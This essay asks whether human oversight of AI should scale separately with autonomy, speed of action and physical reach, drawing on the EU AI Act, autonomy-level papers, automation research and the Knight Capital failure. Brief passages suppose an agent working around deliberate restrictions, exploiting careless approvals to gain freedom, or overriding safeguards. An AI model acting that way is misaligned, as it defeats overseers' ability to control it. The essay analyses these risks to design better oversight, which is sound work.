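# Should AI oversight scale separately with autonomy, automation and physical reach?

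## The question and its three factors

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means any arrangement that lets people check, approve, limit, stop or correct what an AI system does, before, during or after it acts. A bank clerk exercises oversight by approving a payment that a program has drafted, as does an engineer who caps the size of the program's payments or an auditor who reads its records a month later. Oversight takes time and money, so rule-makers have to decide how much each system needs. Many tie the amount to a single scale, usually how autonomous the system is.

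Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to monitor a high-risk AI system, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but the article gives no method for weighing these against one another. It names autonomy but not speed or physical effect, so both have to be considered under "risks" or "context of use". These rules start to apply in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and in August 2028 for the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a staff research note updated in October 2026.

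Autonomy may not deserve special mention. How independently a system decides, how fast and how often it acts, and what it can change in the physical world are different properties. They often rise together, but if they can vary separately, a rule that tracks only one of them will sometimes put supervision in the wrong place.

### Autonomy, automation and reach

Autonomy is how far a system chooses its own steps towards a goal without a person deciding or approving them. Automation ordinarily means a machine doing work that a person would otherwise do. A toaster, for example, automates a chore without choosing any of the steps. But a machine that takes over a job usually takes over the small decisions within it too, and both words suggest that no human is involved. People use the words interchangeably, and official vocabularies have not settled the distinction.

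*Information technology* (2022), the AI vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, distinguishes automation from autonomy most sharply. It defines a system as automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions, and as autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. By that test, a driverless taxi that keeps to the city its makers chose is not autonomous. ISO/IEC accordingly describe AI systems as having "varying levels of automation", while Article 3 of the AI Act defines the same class of systems as having "varying levels of autonomy".

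Other definitions of automation and autonomy overlap. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a US aviation design standard, defines automation as the "independent accomplishment" of a function that a human used to perform, and independence is what most people mean by autonomy. A draft lexicon from the British standards body BSI (2024) defines autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control, and adds that more automation can enable autonomy. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a well-known scale of machine decision-making in 2000, cited in MITRE's *Automation in Aviation*, that is called "Levels of Automation". The German research institute Fraunhofer IESE holds that so-called autonomous driving is strictly only automated driving, and the engineering society SAE International discourages the word "autonomous" in J3016, its standard for driving automation.

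In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) traced much of the confusion about autonomy to the word's use for three independent ideas: the control a person keeps over the machine, the complexity of the machine, and the task it performs. They pointed out that a land mine and a toaster both work by simple mechanical switches and run without a person in control once someone has activated them, but their risks are radically different.

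For oversight, it helps to define automation as how quickly a system acts and how many actions it takes, counted across all its running copies, and to leave out anything to do with deciding. The copies matter because software is easy to duplicate. A thousand copies of a slow program, each acting once a minute, together act about 17 times a second.

Physical reach is what a system can change in the material world, directly through machines or indirectly through people, institutions and infrastructure. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) distinguish simulated, mediated and physical environments, which helps to grade physical reach. In a simulated environment, someone can often reset what the system has done. In a mediated environment, a person has to act on the system's output before it affects the outside world. In a physical environment,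 the system moves objects itself, and the effects may be permanent.

Physical reach differs from action space, which is the set of actions that a system's tools and permissions allow. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates action space from autonomy. A program that can edit every file in a company has a large action space, but its physical reach may still be small if nothing outside the computers depends on those files.

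### Each factor on its own

An AI research agent in a sealed test environment can have very high autonomy. Given a question, it picks its sources from a stored library, writes and runs its own code, and replaces plans that fail, all without asking anyone. But only one copy runs, it works slowly, and nothing it does affects any system outside the environment, so if it makes bad decisions all day, the only loss is that day's computing.

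Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by how little they involve their users. At the highest level, the user can only watch and, in an emergency, switch the agent off. They think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but allow that careful development may be justified in a closed environment. The closed-environment example depends on the environment staying closed and on people checking the agent's findings before acting on them, since anyone who acts on unchecked findings gives the agent a reach it would otherwise lack.

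A trading program that follows fixed rules and sends thousands of orders a second has almost no autonomy, because a programmer settled every response in advance, and it moves no physical object. A similar system failed at the US brokerage Knight Capital on August 1, 2012. The firm had incorrectly installed new code in an order router, and certain orders triggered an old, defective function that left the router unable to detect when it had filled an order. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $115 an order.

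A remote-controlled crane has physical reach but little autonomy or automation. An operator decides every movement, so there is no machine judgement to supervise, and the crane makes only a few lifts an hour. Yet a load of several tonnes can kill someone with one bad swing. Military drones were similar when Scharre and Horowitz wrote. Pilots flew them remotely, with relatively little automation, and a person controlled any use of weapons.

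The research agent has the most autonomy of the three systems, with the other two nearly tied for last, but it could do the least harm in an hour.

Most real systems mix the factors, and how we describe the mix depends on how we define them. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which runs in the background and does a high volume of sums without supervision. They class it as potentially high in autonomy because no user is involved. If autonomy means choosing one's own steps, the agent may have very little, and the volume of its work is what needs attention.

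### Where the factors enter risk

Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. IMDA uses the same pair under the names likelihood and impact. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so that a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $10,000 counts as $100. For a system that acts many times, the product breaks down further:

expected harm = N × p × (1 − s) × h

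N is the number of actions in a given period, and p is the chance that each one is a harmful error. The chance that someone or something stops such an error in time is s, and h is the average harm from an error that gets through.

Autonomy mainly affects p. IMDA reasons that an agent free to define its own workflow is less predictable than one that follows a set procedure, which makes errors more likely. But Feng and colleagues acknowledge that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, the user's intervention may introduce errors that the agent alone would have avoided.

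Speed and volume set N. Physical reach mainly affects h. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a medical AI that suggests a diagnosis for a doctor to review with one that administers the treatment itself through connected devices. The two could be wrong equally often, but the second's errors would likely do more harm. However, a system with no physical reach can still do severe harm, as Knight's router did, because h has other sources too. IMDA's list of what raises impact includes access to sensitive data and the difficulty of reversing an action.

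All three factors affect s, the chance of stopping an error. A system that chooses its own steps may give people few points at which to check its work, and a fast system may finish before anyone can check. Physical damage often cannot be undone by the time someone notices it. The factors can therefore compound even though they are defined separately. For example, a reviewer might catch nine errors in ten at first, but only five in ten when the system doubles its pace. If twice as many errors occur and five times the share gets through, the harm is ten times as great.

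The formula gives an average, which can hide whether errors occur separately or together. When many actions or copies share one fault, they may all go wrong at once, which engineers call correlated failure. A large brokerage could absorb an occasional $115 mistake for decades, but four million of them in one morning would add up to $460 million, a loss much harder to absorb.

### Forms of oversight

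People have four main ways of acting on these quantities. One is prior approval, where the system waits for a person to agree before it acts. Scharre and Horowitz describe this as having a human "in the loop". It catches errors before they do harm, provided the reviewer has the time and knowledge to judge. At 1,500 orders a second, with ten seconds to review each order, it would require 15,000 reviewers. Even at lower rates, reviewers tire. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has worked well so far. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, since a low rate may mean they are approving proposals without checking them.

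Under live supervision, the system keeps running while a person watches and can step in. This is called having a human "on the loop". The stop button in Article 14 is a tool for this kind of oversight. The person does not have to approve each action, but needs enough time to intervene between the first sign of trouble and the harm. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had defensive weapons with a supervised mode, for attacks too fast for a person to respond to in time.

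Hard limits are boundaries that people set in advance and the system cannot cross. Examples are a spending ceiling, a cap on requests per minute, read-only access to a database, and a device that stops a crane from lifting too much. These limits work at the system's speed, without anyone having to watch. IMDA recommends building them into the software that controls access, because an agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt.

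Later audit means examining records after the event. It cannot prevent the harm it uncovers, but it may allow a repair and can lower the error rate from then on.

Oversight takes different forms that have no common unit. If an organisation drops approvals and tightens its hard limits, there is no way to say whether its total oversight went up or down. Dayos, an automation company whose practice IMDA describes, uses several forms for one IT-support agent. The agent handles password resets with only the user's confirmation, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of these cases biweekly. If the agent diagnoses a failed connection between two systems, an engineer has to approve the repair. The agent may not handle security changes at all.

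Forms of oversight also differ in how they affect autonomy. If a person must approve every step, that person makes part of the choice, so prior approval reduces the autonomy it is meant to address. Hard limits narrow the system's choices but can leave it free within them, and an audit doesn't change past choices. Some definitions, such as BSI's, treat autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control. If less oversight makes a system more autonomous, a rule that oversight must rise with autonomy requires the most oversight where, by definition, there is the least. The rule makes sense only if it means increasing one form of oversight as another decreases, for instance setting tighter limits when fewer steps need approval.

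### Four answers on offer

Regulators, researchers and developers have proposed four ways of deciding what oversight a system needs. One law can combine several of them, as the AI Act does.

1. Use one autonomy scale, with stricter oversight at higher levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite the regulation of self-driving vehicles, which has typically tailored its guidance to a vehicle's level of autonomy.

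2. Grade the factors separately and give each its own controls. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves score autonomy apart from "efficacy", a system's power to affect its environment, and name speed of action as a dimension that could be added.

3. Look only at consequences, meaning how likely and how severe the harm is, and treat autonomy, speed and reach as rough stand-ins for them. The German regulator's guide, Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, describes the AI Act's approach in these terms: the higher the risk of an application, the stricter the regulation.

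4. Set thresholds on capability, so that stronger safeguards apply once a model is able to do certain things. Feng and colleagues find thresholds of this sort in the safety policies of the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the AI Act, as the European Parliament note explains, regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

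## Autonomy: how much the system decides for itself

Engineers graded autonomy long before AI agents existed, mostly under the name "levels of automation". All the scales are meant to measure how much of a decision a machine takes over from a person, but they use different criteria: who approves an action, which stages of the work the machine performs, what role the user keeps, or what the program's code permits. So the same systems can rank in different orders on different scales.

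### From ten levels to four stages

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their robot arms, set out the best-known early scale. The version that later researchers usually cite has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers every option at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 to level 9 it acts without waiting for the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only when asked at level 8, and reports only when it decides a report is necessary at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

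The steps in the middle matter most for oversight. If the person has stopped paying attention, nothing happens at level 5, but the action goes ahead at level 6. At level 7 the person can no longer prevent it. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports, which affects later audits more than it affects who decides.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the scale by function. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out, and each stage can have its own level of automation. In a hospital, software might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and deliver the drug through a pump. One hospital could fully automate the diagnosis and leave the treatment to a doctor, while another did the reverse. Neither arrangement is clearly more autonomous,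 because nobody has a way to convert a level at one stage into a level at another.

Several airlines began with a strict hierarchy of automation levels for the cockpit, according to a US aviation working group that Jamieson and Skraaning cite in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. The hierarchy did not fit because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations. Those airlines dropped it and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

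### One task, five user roles

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, returns to a single scale but bases it on the user's role. The paper illustrates the scale with one agent and one request for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

At level 1 the user is an **operator** who does the planning, and the agent does only what the user requests or approves. It suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises an article at the click of a button, and offers to complete lines of code once the user starts analysing data.

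At level 2 the user is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. They divide the work, with the agent reading and summarising reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can change the agent's work or take it over at any point.

At level 3 the user is a **consultant**, who advises but no longer does the work. The user might ask the agent to hold off on the data analysis until they have seen its research questions. The agent asks which areas of the literature deserve closer reading and checks its references with the user. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to edit its output or take control.

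At level 4 the user is an **approver**. Before the work starts, the user lists the actions that need permission, such as logging in to a website. The agent displays its plan without inviting comment, picks the datasets itself, asks for passwords when it needs them and skips any other articles it cannot open. Near the end it proposes a format for the report and waits for a yes or no. A level 3 agent might instead ask what the user wants from the report.

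At level 5 the user is an **observer**, who makes the request and gets back a finished report with code and charts. While the system works, the user can read the activity log or press an emergency switch that stops everything, but cannot redirect the work.

### Autonomy as a design choice

The agent's model, tools and environment are the same at all five levels. Feng and colleagues therefore argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what an agent can do and where it operates. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined chore. Others have tied autonomy to ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of agent criteria, describes levels that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, which rise with progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities.

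Feng and colleagues seem right that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy, although the agent's ability will still influence the choice. Few developers would let an agent run alone for a week if it usually went wrong within an hour. But because ability doesn't determine the level, a regulator can require more user involvement without requiring a weaker model.

Feng and colleagues also count an AI agent as a user when it requests another agent's services. Two agents could therefore collaborate closely at level 2 without any human taking part, so a rule meant to secure human oversight would have to specify that the user is human.

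They propose autonomy certificates to make the levels enforceable. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The certificate would need renewal if the developer later added, for example, a tool for editing databases.

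To find an agent's level, they suggest an "assisted evaluation". Testers choose a pass mark and run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it passes, it counts as level 5. If it fails, they repeat the test with a user who gives approvals, then one who gives advice, and so on until it passes. The least user involvement the agent needs to pass determines its level.

This procedure doesn't fully separate autonomy from ability. An agent that never consults anyone but often fails would be rated at a lower level than an equally independent agent that succeeds, though a person has no more control over it. Testers would also need to record whether the agent stops and waits for its user. Even then, agents at different levels may pose similar risks. Feng and colleagues argue that this is true of an agent that can earn money by itself and one that needs only a user's simple approval to do so.

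### Reading autonomy from code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried to assess agents without running them. They inspected programs built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for connecting language models to tools and to one another, and scored each as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two attributes cover "impact": the actions a program can take and the environment it runs in. The other three cover "oversight": how it organises its agents' interactions, whether it consults a person, and how well people can observe it.

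Many scores depend on settings. In AutoGen, one setting determines whether an agent waits for a human after every step, only at the end, or never, and another determines whether code runs inside a container, a sealed-off software environment that protects the host computer. Three researchers rated ten applications this way. Their agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.65 for consulting a person but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers add their own tools that are harder to classify.

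The method measures more than autonomy, since its impact attributes describe the action space. Cihon and colleagues included them because earlier definitions and standards, such as the driving levels, also take account of the environment. But a system that could do more damage than another can have less freedom from its user. GPT-Academic, one of the ten applications, scored "higher" for both actions and environment because it could run arbitrary code with access to the internet and the host machine, yet it always consulted its user. AutoTx never consulted anyone, but it had preset tools and a protected container. Cihon and colleagues publish the five scores separately, which preserves this difference where a single total would hide it.

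Code also doesn't fully show how people take part. One agent in a program may talk to the user while several others work unseen. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and conclude that the answer may depend on the actions involved. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a low-effort first look, but object that it does not capture how user and agent interact. Code inspection did show that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, so safer defaults might change many agents at once.

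### How autonomy raises risk

When a system picks its own steps, its developers cannot review every sequence in advance. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, warn that operations which look safe one at a time may combine in harmful ways. Persistence adds to the problem. When a level 5 agent, as Feng and colleagues describe it, meets an obstacle, it keeps trying or changes its approach to avoid it. That is useful if the obstacle is a broken link, but the obstacle could also be a deliberate restriction.

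Errors can also compound. Suppose each step is correct with probability q, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability qⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a ten-step run succeeds about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step run only about 37%. A competent reviewer who corrected the work after every ten steps would stop mistakes from carrying over. The calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that notices and repairs its own errors. It also treats errors as independent, whereas one wrong assumption at the start may cause many later errors.

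Higher autonomy usually means fewer occasions for such a review, and those that remain may not expose the agent's mistakes. In the research example, the level 4 agent contacts its user about passwords and the format of the report. Neither request would reveal that it had chosen a misleading dataset. An agent tends to ask for help when it is stuck, and it can be mistaken without being stuck. Feng and colleagues add that a misaligned agent, one with aims contrary to its user's, could exploit careless approvals to gain more freedom.

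### The supervisor's skill and attention

Autonomy also changes the people who are supposed to supervise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied the control of industrial plants, made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers often automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to handle whatever they could not automate. This usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

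Monitoring an automated system and taking over from it are both harder than they sound. Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be out of practice when they need to take over. Knowledge of the process fades too, and new operators may never acquire it. Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, whereas someone who takes over in an emergency has to act on very little information. Takeover also requires more skill than ordinary operation, because it is needed mostly when something has gone wrong.

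Operators' attention is just as unreliable. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The problem is deeper when a machine is used because it decides better or faster than a person, since the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Someone supervising an AI agent whose work they could not have done themselves is in much the same position.

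Bainbridge's paper argued from earlier research, and later experiments tested its argument. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 of these experiments in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the machine did more at one stage or took over later stages. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the degrees and the outcomes, then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order).

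When the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance, with an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments. When it failed and people had to take over, more automation was associated with worse performance (−0.34 across nine experiments). More automation was also associated with lower awareness of the situation (−0.29 across 11 experiments), although only five of those experiments showed a decline, while four showed no effect and two showed an increase. Because the researchers ranked outcomes by statistical significance, these figures indicate how consistent the pattern was, not how large the effects were.

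The pattern was strongest where automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six appear to have measured recovery from failure. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), one of the 18 studies, also found mixed effects. Automating the execution of the task harmed people's recovery when the system failed, but automating the choice of options was associated with higher awareness.

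Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these findings apply to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 studies used participants who were not students, and those four show little of the trade-off. Their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator found no effect on routine performance, and awareness improved as automation increased. But only one of these five studies measured how well people took over after a failure, and it found no effect. The evidence on professionals therefore weakens any claim that automation always impairs the people supervising it, but their response to failures remains almost untested.

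### The case for putting autonomy first

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue most strongly that autonomy is the leading factor. They argue that risks to people increase as users cede control, and that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. Their five levels are based on how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it chooses tools and how to use them, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

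They collected descriptions of agents from research, products and news reports, and considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security. They expected both benefits and risks to grow for some values, such as efficiency and assistance to users, and expected the risks to increase for privacy, safety and security. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They based this argument on how agents work and did not measure the rate of harm at each level of autonomy.

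Many of the paper's most serious examples also depend on what the agent can affect. An agent could empty a bank account if someone had connected it to one. The examples involving loss of life concern systems such as autonomous surgeons and missile controls. The paper also cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. The case is good evidence for keeping a human check, but the danger did not depend on the computers choosing their own steps. Their false warning was dangerous because nuclear forces stood ready to act on it.

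Their definition of full autonomy has a similar complication, because an agent that can write and run any code has a very large action space as well as freedom to decide. Eight of the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues inspected received the top score for actions, which is given to programs that can execute arbitrary code. A ban based only on running new code would cover a great deal of ordinary software. Mitchell and colleagues also specify that the code goes "beyond predefined constraints", which would exempt an agent confined to a secure test environment. Their objection is then to autonomy without effective limits, and much of the danger comes from the lack of limits.

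One reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that the research agent in its sealed test environment has very high autonomy but can do almost no harm, so autonomy alone should not set the amount of oversight. This reply works only if the limits on the agent hold. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent might devise a way to override a safeguard. It might also find a route to some effect nobody had listed among its abilities. Autonomy then makes any estimate of the possible damage less reliable. Consequences are the better guide to how much oversight the agent needs if software outside its control enforces the limits, but its autonomy should count for much more if the limits are only instructions it has to follow.

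### Oversight that autonomy calls for

Because autonomy concerns choices, oversight should focus on the ones that matter. A person can review the plan before work begins, and again if the agent changes it substantially. Checks at regular intervals limit how far an error can spread. Approval is most useful before actions with serious consequences, and if requests are few, the reviewer has time to consider each one. Feng and colleagues would also match tests to an agent's level of autonomy. They would closely examine long-term planning at levels 4 and 5, and how well an agent judges when and how to ask for feedback at levels 2 and 3.

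Delegation needs its own limit. Cihon and colleagues mention an AutoGen feature that can let an agent create any number of sub-agents, each making decisions the user may never see. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes autonomy levels that are separate from permission to act. An agent at level A2 needs approval for each consequential action, an agent at A3 may act alone within set bounds, and only an agent at A4 may pass limited authority to others.

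Supervisors also need help. Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for rare events and systems that fail obviously, since a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control. An agent that works around every obstacle without reporting it could hide problems in the same way. When a person must follow the machine's decisions in detail, Bainbridge thought the machine should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. The FAA design standard requires that users have meaningful tasks at every level of automation, because they cannot stay aware of a system's state passively.

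Operators could keep their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful systems would need the most training, because their operators would rarely have to intervene. But practice helps only when there is time to respond. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge saw no substitute for a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she concluded that the process should not be built.

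## Automation: how fast and how often the system acts

A skilled, attentive supervisor can still fail to oversee a machine that acts more often than a person can check or faster than a person can respond. This can happen even if the machine makes no choices of its own.

### Review capacity

Suppose an AI agent takes 600 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one. The reviewer can check 120 an hour, or 20% of them. If the organisation runs ten such agents, they take 6,000 actions an hour and the same reviewer sees only 2%. In general, if R reviewers each need t seconds per check, the share of N hourly actions they can cover, up to a maximum of 100%, is

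share reviewed = 3,600 × R / (t × N)

Checking everything would take five reviewers for one agent and 50 for ten, which may defeat the purpose of automation. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale.

The easiest way to raise the share is to reduce t. One reviewer could approve all 600 actions by spending six seconds on each, or all 6,000 by spending 0.6 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a sentence. The records would still show that a human approved every action. IMDA suggests monitoring reviewers' response times, which would reveal approvals this fast.

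A better option is to review only the actions that could do serious harm. If one in 50 of the 6,000 actions could, there are 120 to review an hour, the most one reviewer can handle. But someone has to sort the actions correctly, because a dangerous action that looks routine gets no review.

Random sampling covers part of that gap. A 2% sample prevents few errors, because it misses at least 98% of them, but it can reveal that something is wrong. If 1% of actions are faulty, a reviewer who checks 120 at random has a 70% chance of finding at least one faulty action. If 5% are faulty, the chance is 99.8%.

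### The time condition

A person can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is irreversible

If an agent drafts a wrong payment at 9 a.m. and the bank sends it at 5 p.m., a supervisor who notices at noon has five hours to cancel it. A supervisor who needs a minute cannot cancel it in time if the agent sends the payment itself and it becomes final within ten seconds.

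The same supervisor could still prevent later payments, so the damage from a stream of actions depends on how many happen before the stop. In the worst case, every action is wrong, and the damage is the rate of action times the response time times the harm per action. Suppose people need five minutes to stop an agent, each wrong payment costs $100, and the firm is willing to lose $10,000. Capping the agent at 100 payments per five minutes, or 1,200 an hour, keeps the loss within that budget whatever the fault is.

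The firm could also hold each payment for an hour before sending it, which gives people longer to catch a mistake. Or it could respond faster, for instance by letting staff stop the agent before they know what is wrong with it.

### Errors that arrive together

If n actions each have a probability p of going wrong, the expected number of errors is np, whether or not the errors are independent. A system that takes 6,000 actions an hour with a 1% error rate therefore makes an average of 60 errors an hour. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the hourly count is √(np(1−p)), or about 8, so the count is usually close to 60 and almost never exceeds 100.

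Now suppose the actions share a fault that spoils everything done in one hour out of every hundred. The average is still 60 errors an hour, but 99 hours have no errors and one has 6,000. A team that could repair 100 errors an hour would easily keep up with the independent errors, but the shared fault would leave it with 60 hours of work at once.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between errors in any two actions, the standard deviation becomes

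√(np(1−p) × [1 + (n−1)ρ])

A correlation of ρ = 0.01 would be hard to detect by comparing a few pairs of actions, yet it raises the standard deviation from about 8 to about 60. Because n multiplies ρ, a weak common cause matters more as the number of actions grows. Copies of an AI agent usually have several strong common causes, since they may run the same model with the same instructions, tools and data. Fleets of driverless cars that run the same software raise the same concern.

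Shared faults are at least easy to spot. In the hour when every action is wrong, the reviewer finds the problem on the first check, after 30 seconds, when the agents have taken about 50 actions. If the reviewer can stop them immediately, that prevents more than 99% of the damage. This works only if the reviewer has information that the fault has not affected. Someone who checks an agent's work against the same outdated database the agent used will approve its mistakes.

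### Knight Capital

Knight Capital's failure in August 2012 combined high speed, a shared fault and a slow human response. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), gives the fullest account, though Knight neither admitted nor denied its findings.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller orders for the market. Its code still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the software switch that had once activated it. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody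 noticed the mistake.

On August 1, the 212 customer orders that reached the eighth server triggered Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. After 45 minutes and 4 million trades in 154 stocks, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning. It lost $460 million on these positions. The errors also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

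Knight had time to prevent this. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, its systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Soon after the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account, but they took too long to decide what to do. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from, and Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The router went on trading while technicians tried to diagnose it. At one point they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

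Automatic checks could have acted sooner. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $150 million a minute, so they would have passed the limit in about a second. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on people watching a screen. It gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

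Knight had installed the new code over several days, a common precaution against shared faults. This did not help because the trading programme that relied on the reused switch did not start until August 1. A staged release protects against a fault only if the first copies run under the conditions that trigger it.

A rule that scaled oversight with autonomy alone would have required very little oversight of the router. The SEC instead emphasized speed, which it said can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

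### Rules aimed at speed

The United States already had a rule for this kind of failure. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which applies to firms that can trade directly on an exchange. According to the SEC's order against Knight, firms must have controls designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a pre-set credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size is out of range, either singly or over a short period. Each year the firm must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify them.

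The rule requires checks before an order reaches the market, so the checks have to work at the speed of the trading. It covers both customers who direct their own trading and brokers' automated systems, and does not grade trading systems by speed or autonomy.

Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm complied with the rule. Their first assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

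In the European Union, automation itself triggers the rules on algorithmic trading. Under the MiFID II directive, trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). An algorithm that only routes orders to a trading venue does not count. In a February 2026 briefing, the EU markets regulator ESMA clarified that trading can still be algorithmic when people intervene in it, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. A firm therefore cannot avoid the rules just by adding a person who approves orders. ESMA (2026) wrote the briefing for national supervisors to clarify existing law in areas where their practices had diverged, including checks on orders before they reach the market.

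The EU rules on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* require firms that trade this way to block orders outside set price ranges, orders of unusually large value or volume, and excessive numbers of messages. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) also requires each firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Rules reproduced in the legal database Better Regulation also require each trading venue to limit the number of orders a member can send per second, and to be able to suspend a member's access or cancel its outstanding orders.

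A kill switch of this kind does not reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would have avoided most of the later trades but still held the positions from the first ten minutes. The order limits matter more in the first seconds of a failure, and the kill switch reduces how long the failure lasts.

The EU also has a numerical test for high-frequency trading. Under the article headed *High frequency algorithmic trading technique*, a firm can meet it by sending an average of at least two messages a second about any single financial instrument on a trading venue. ESMA (2017) says firms should check at least monthly whether their trading means they need authorisation, and venues must give them estimates of their average message rates on request.

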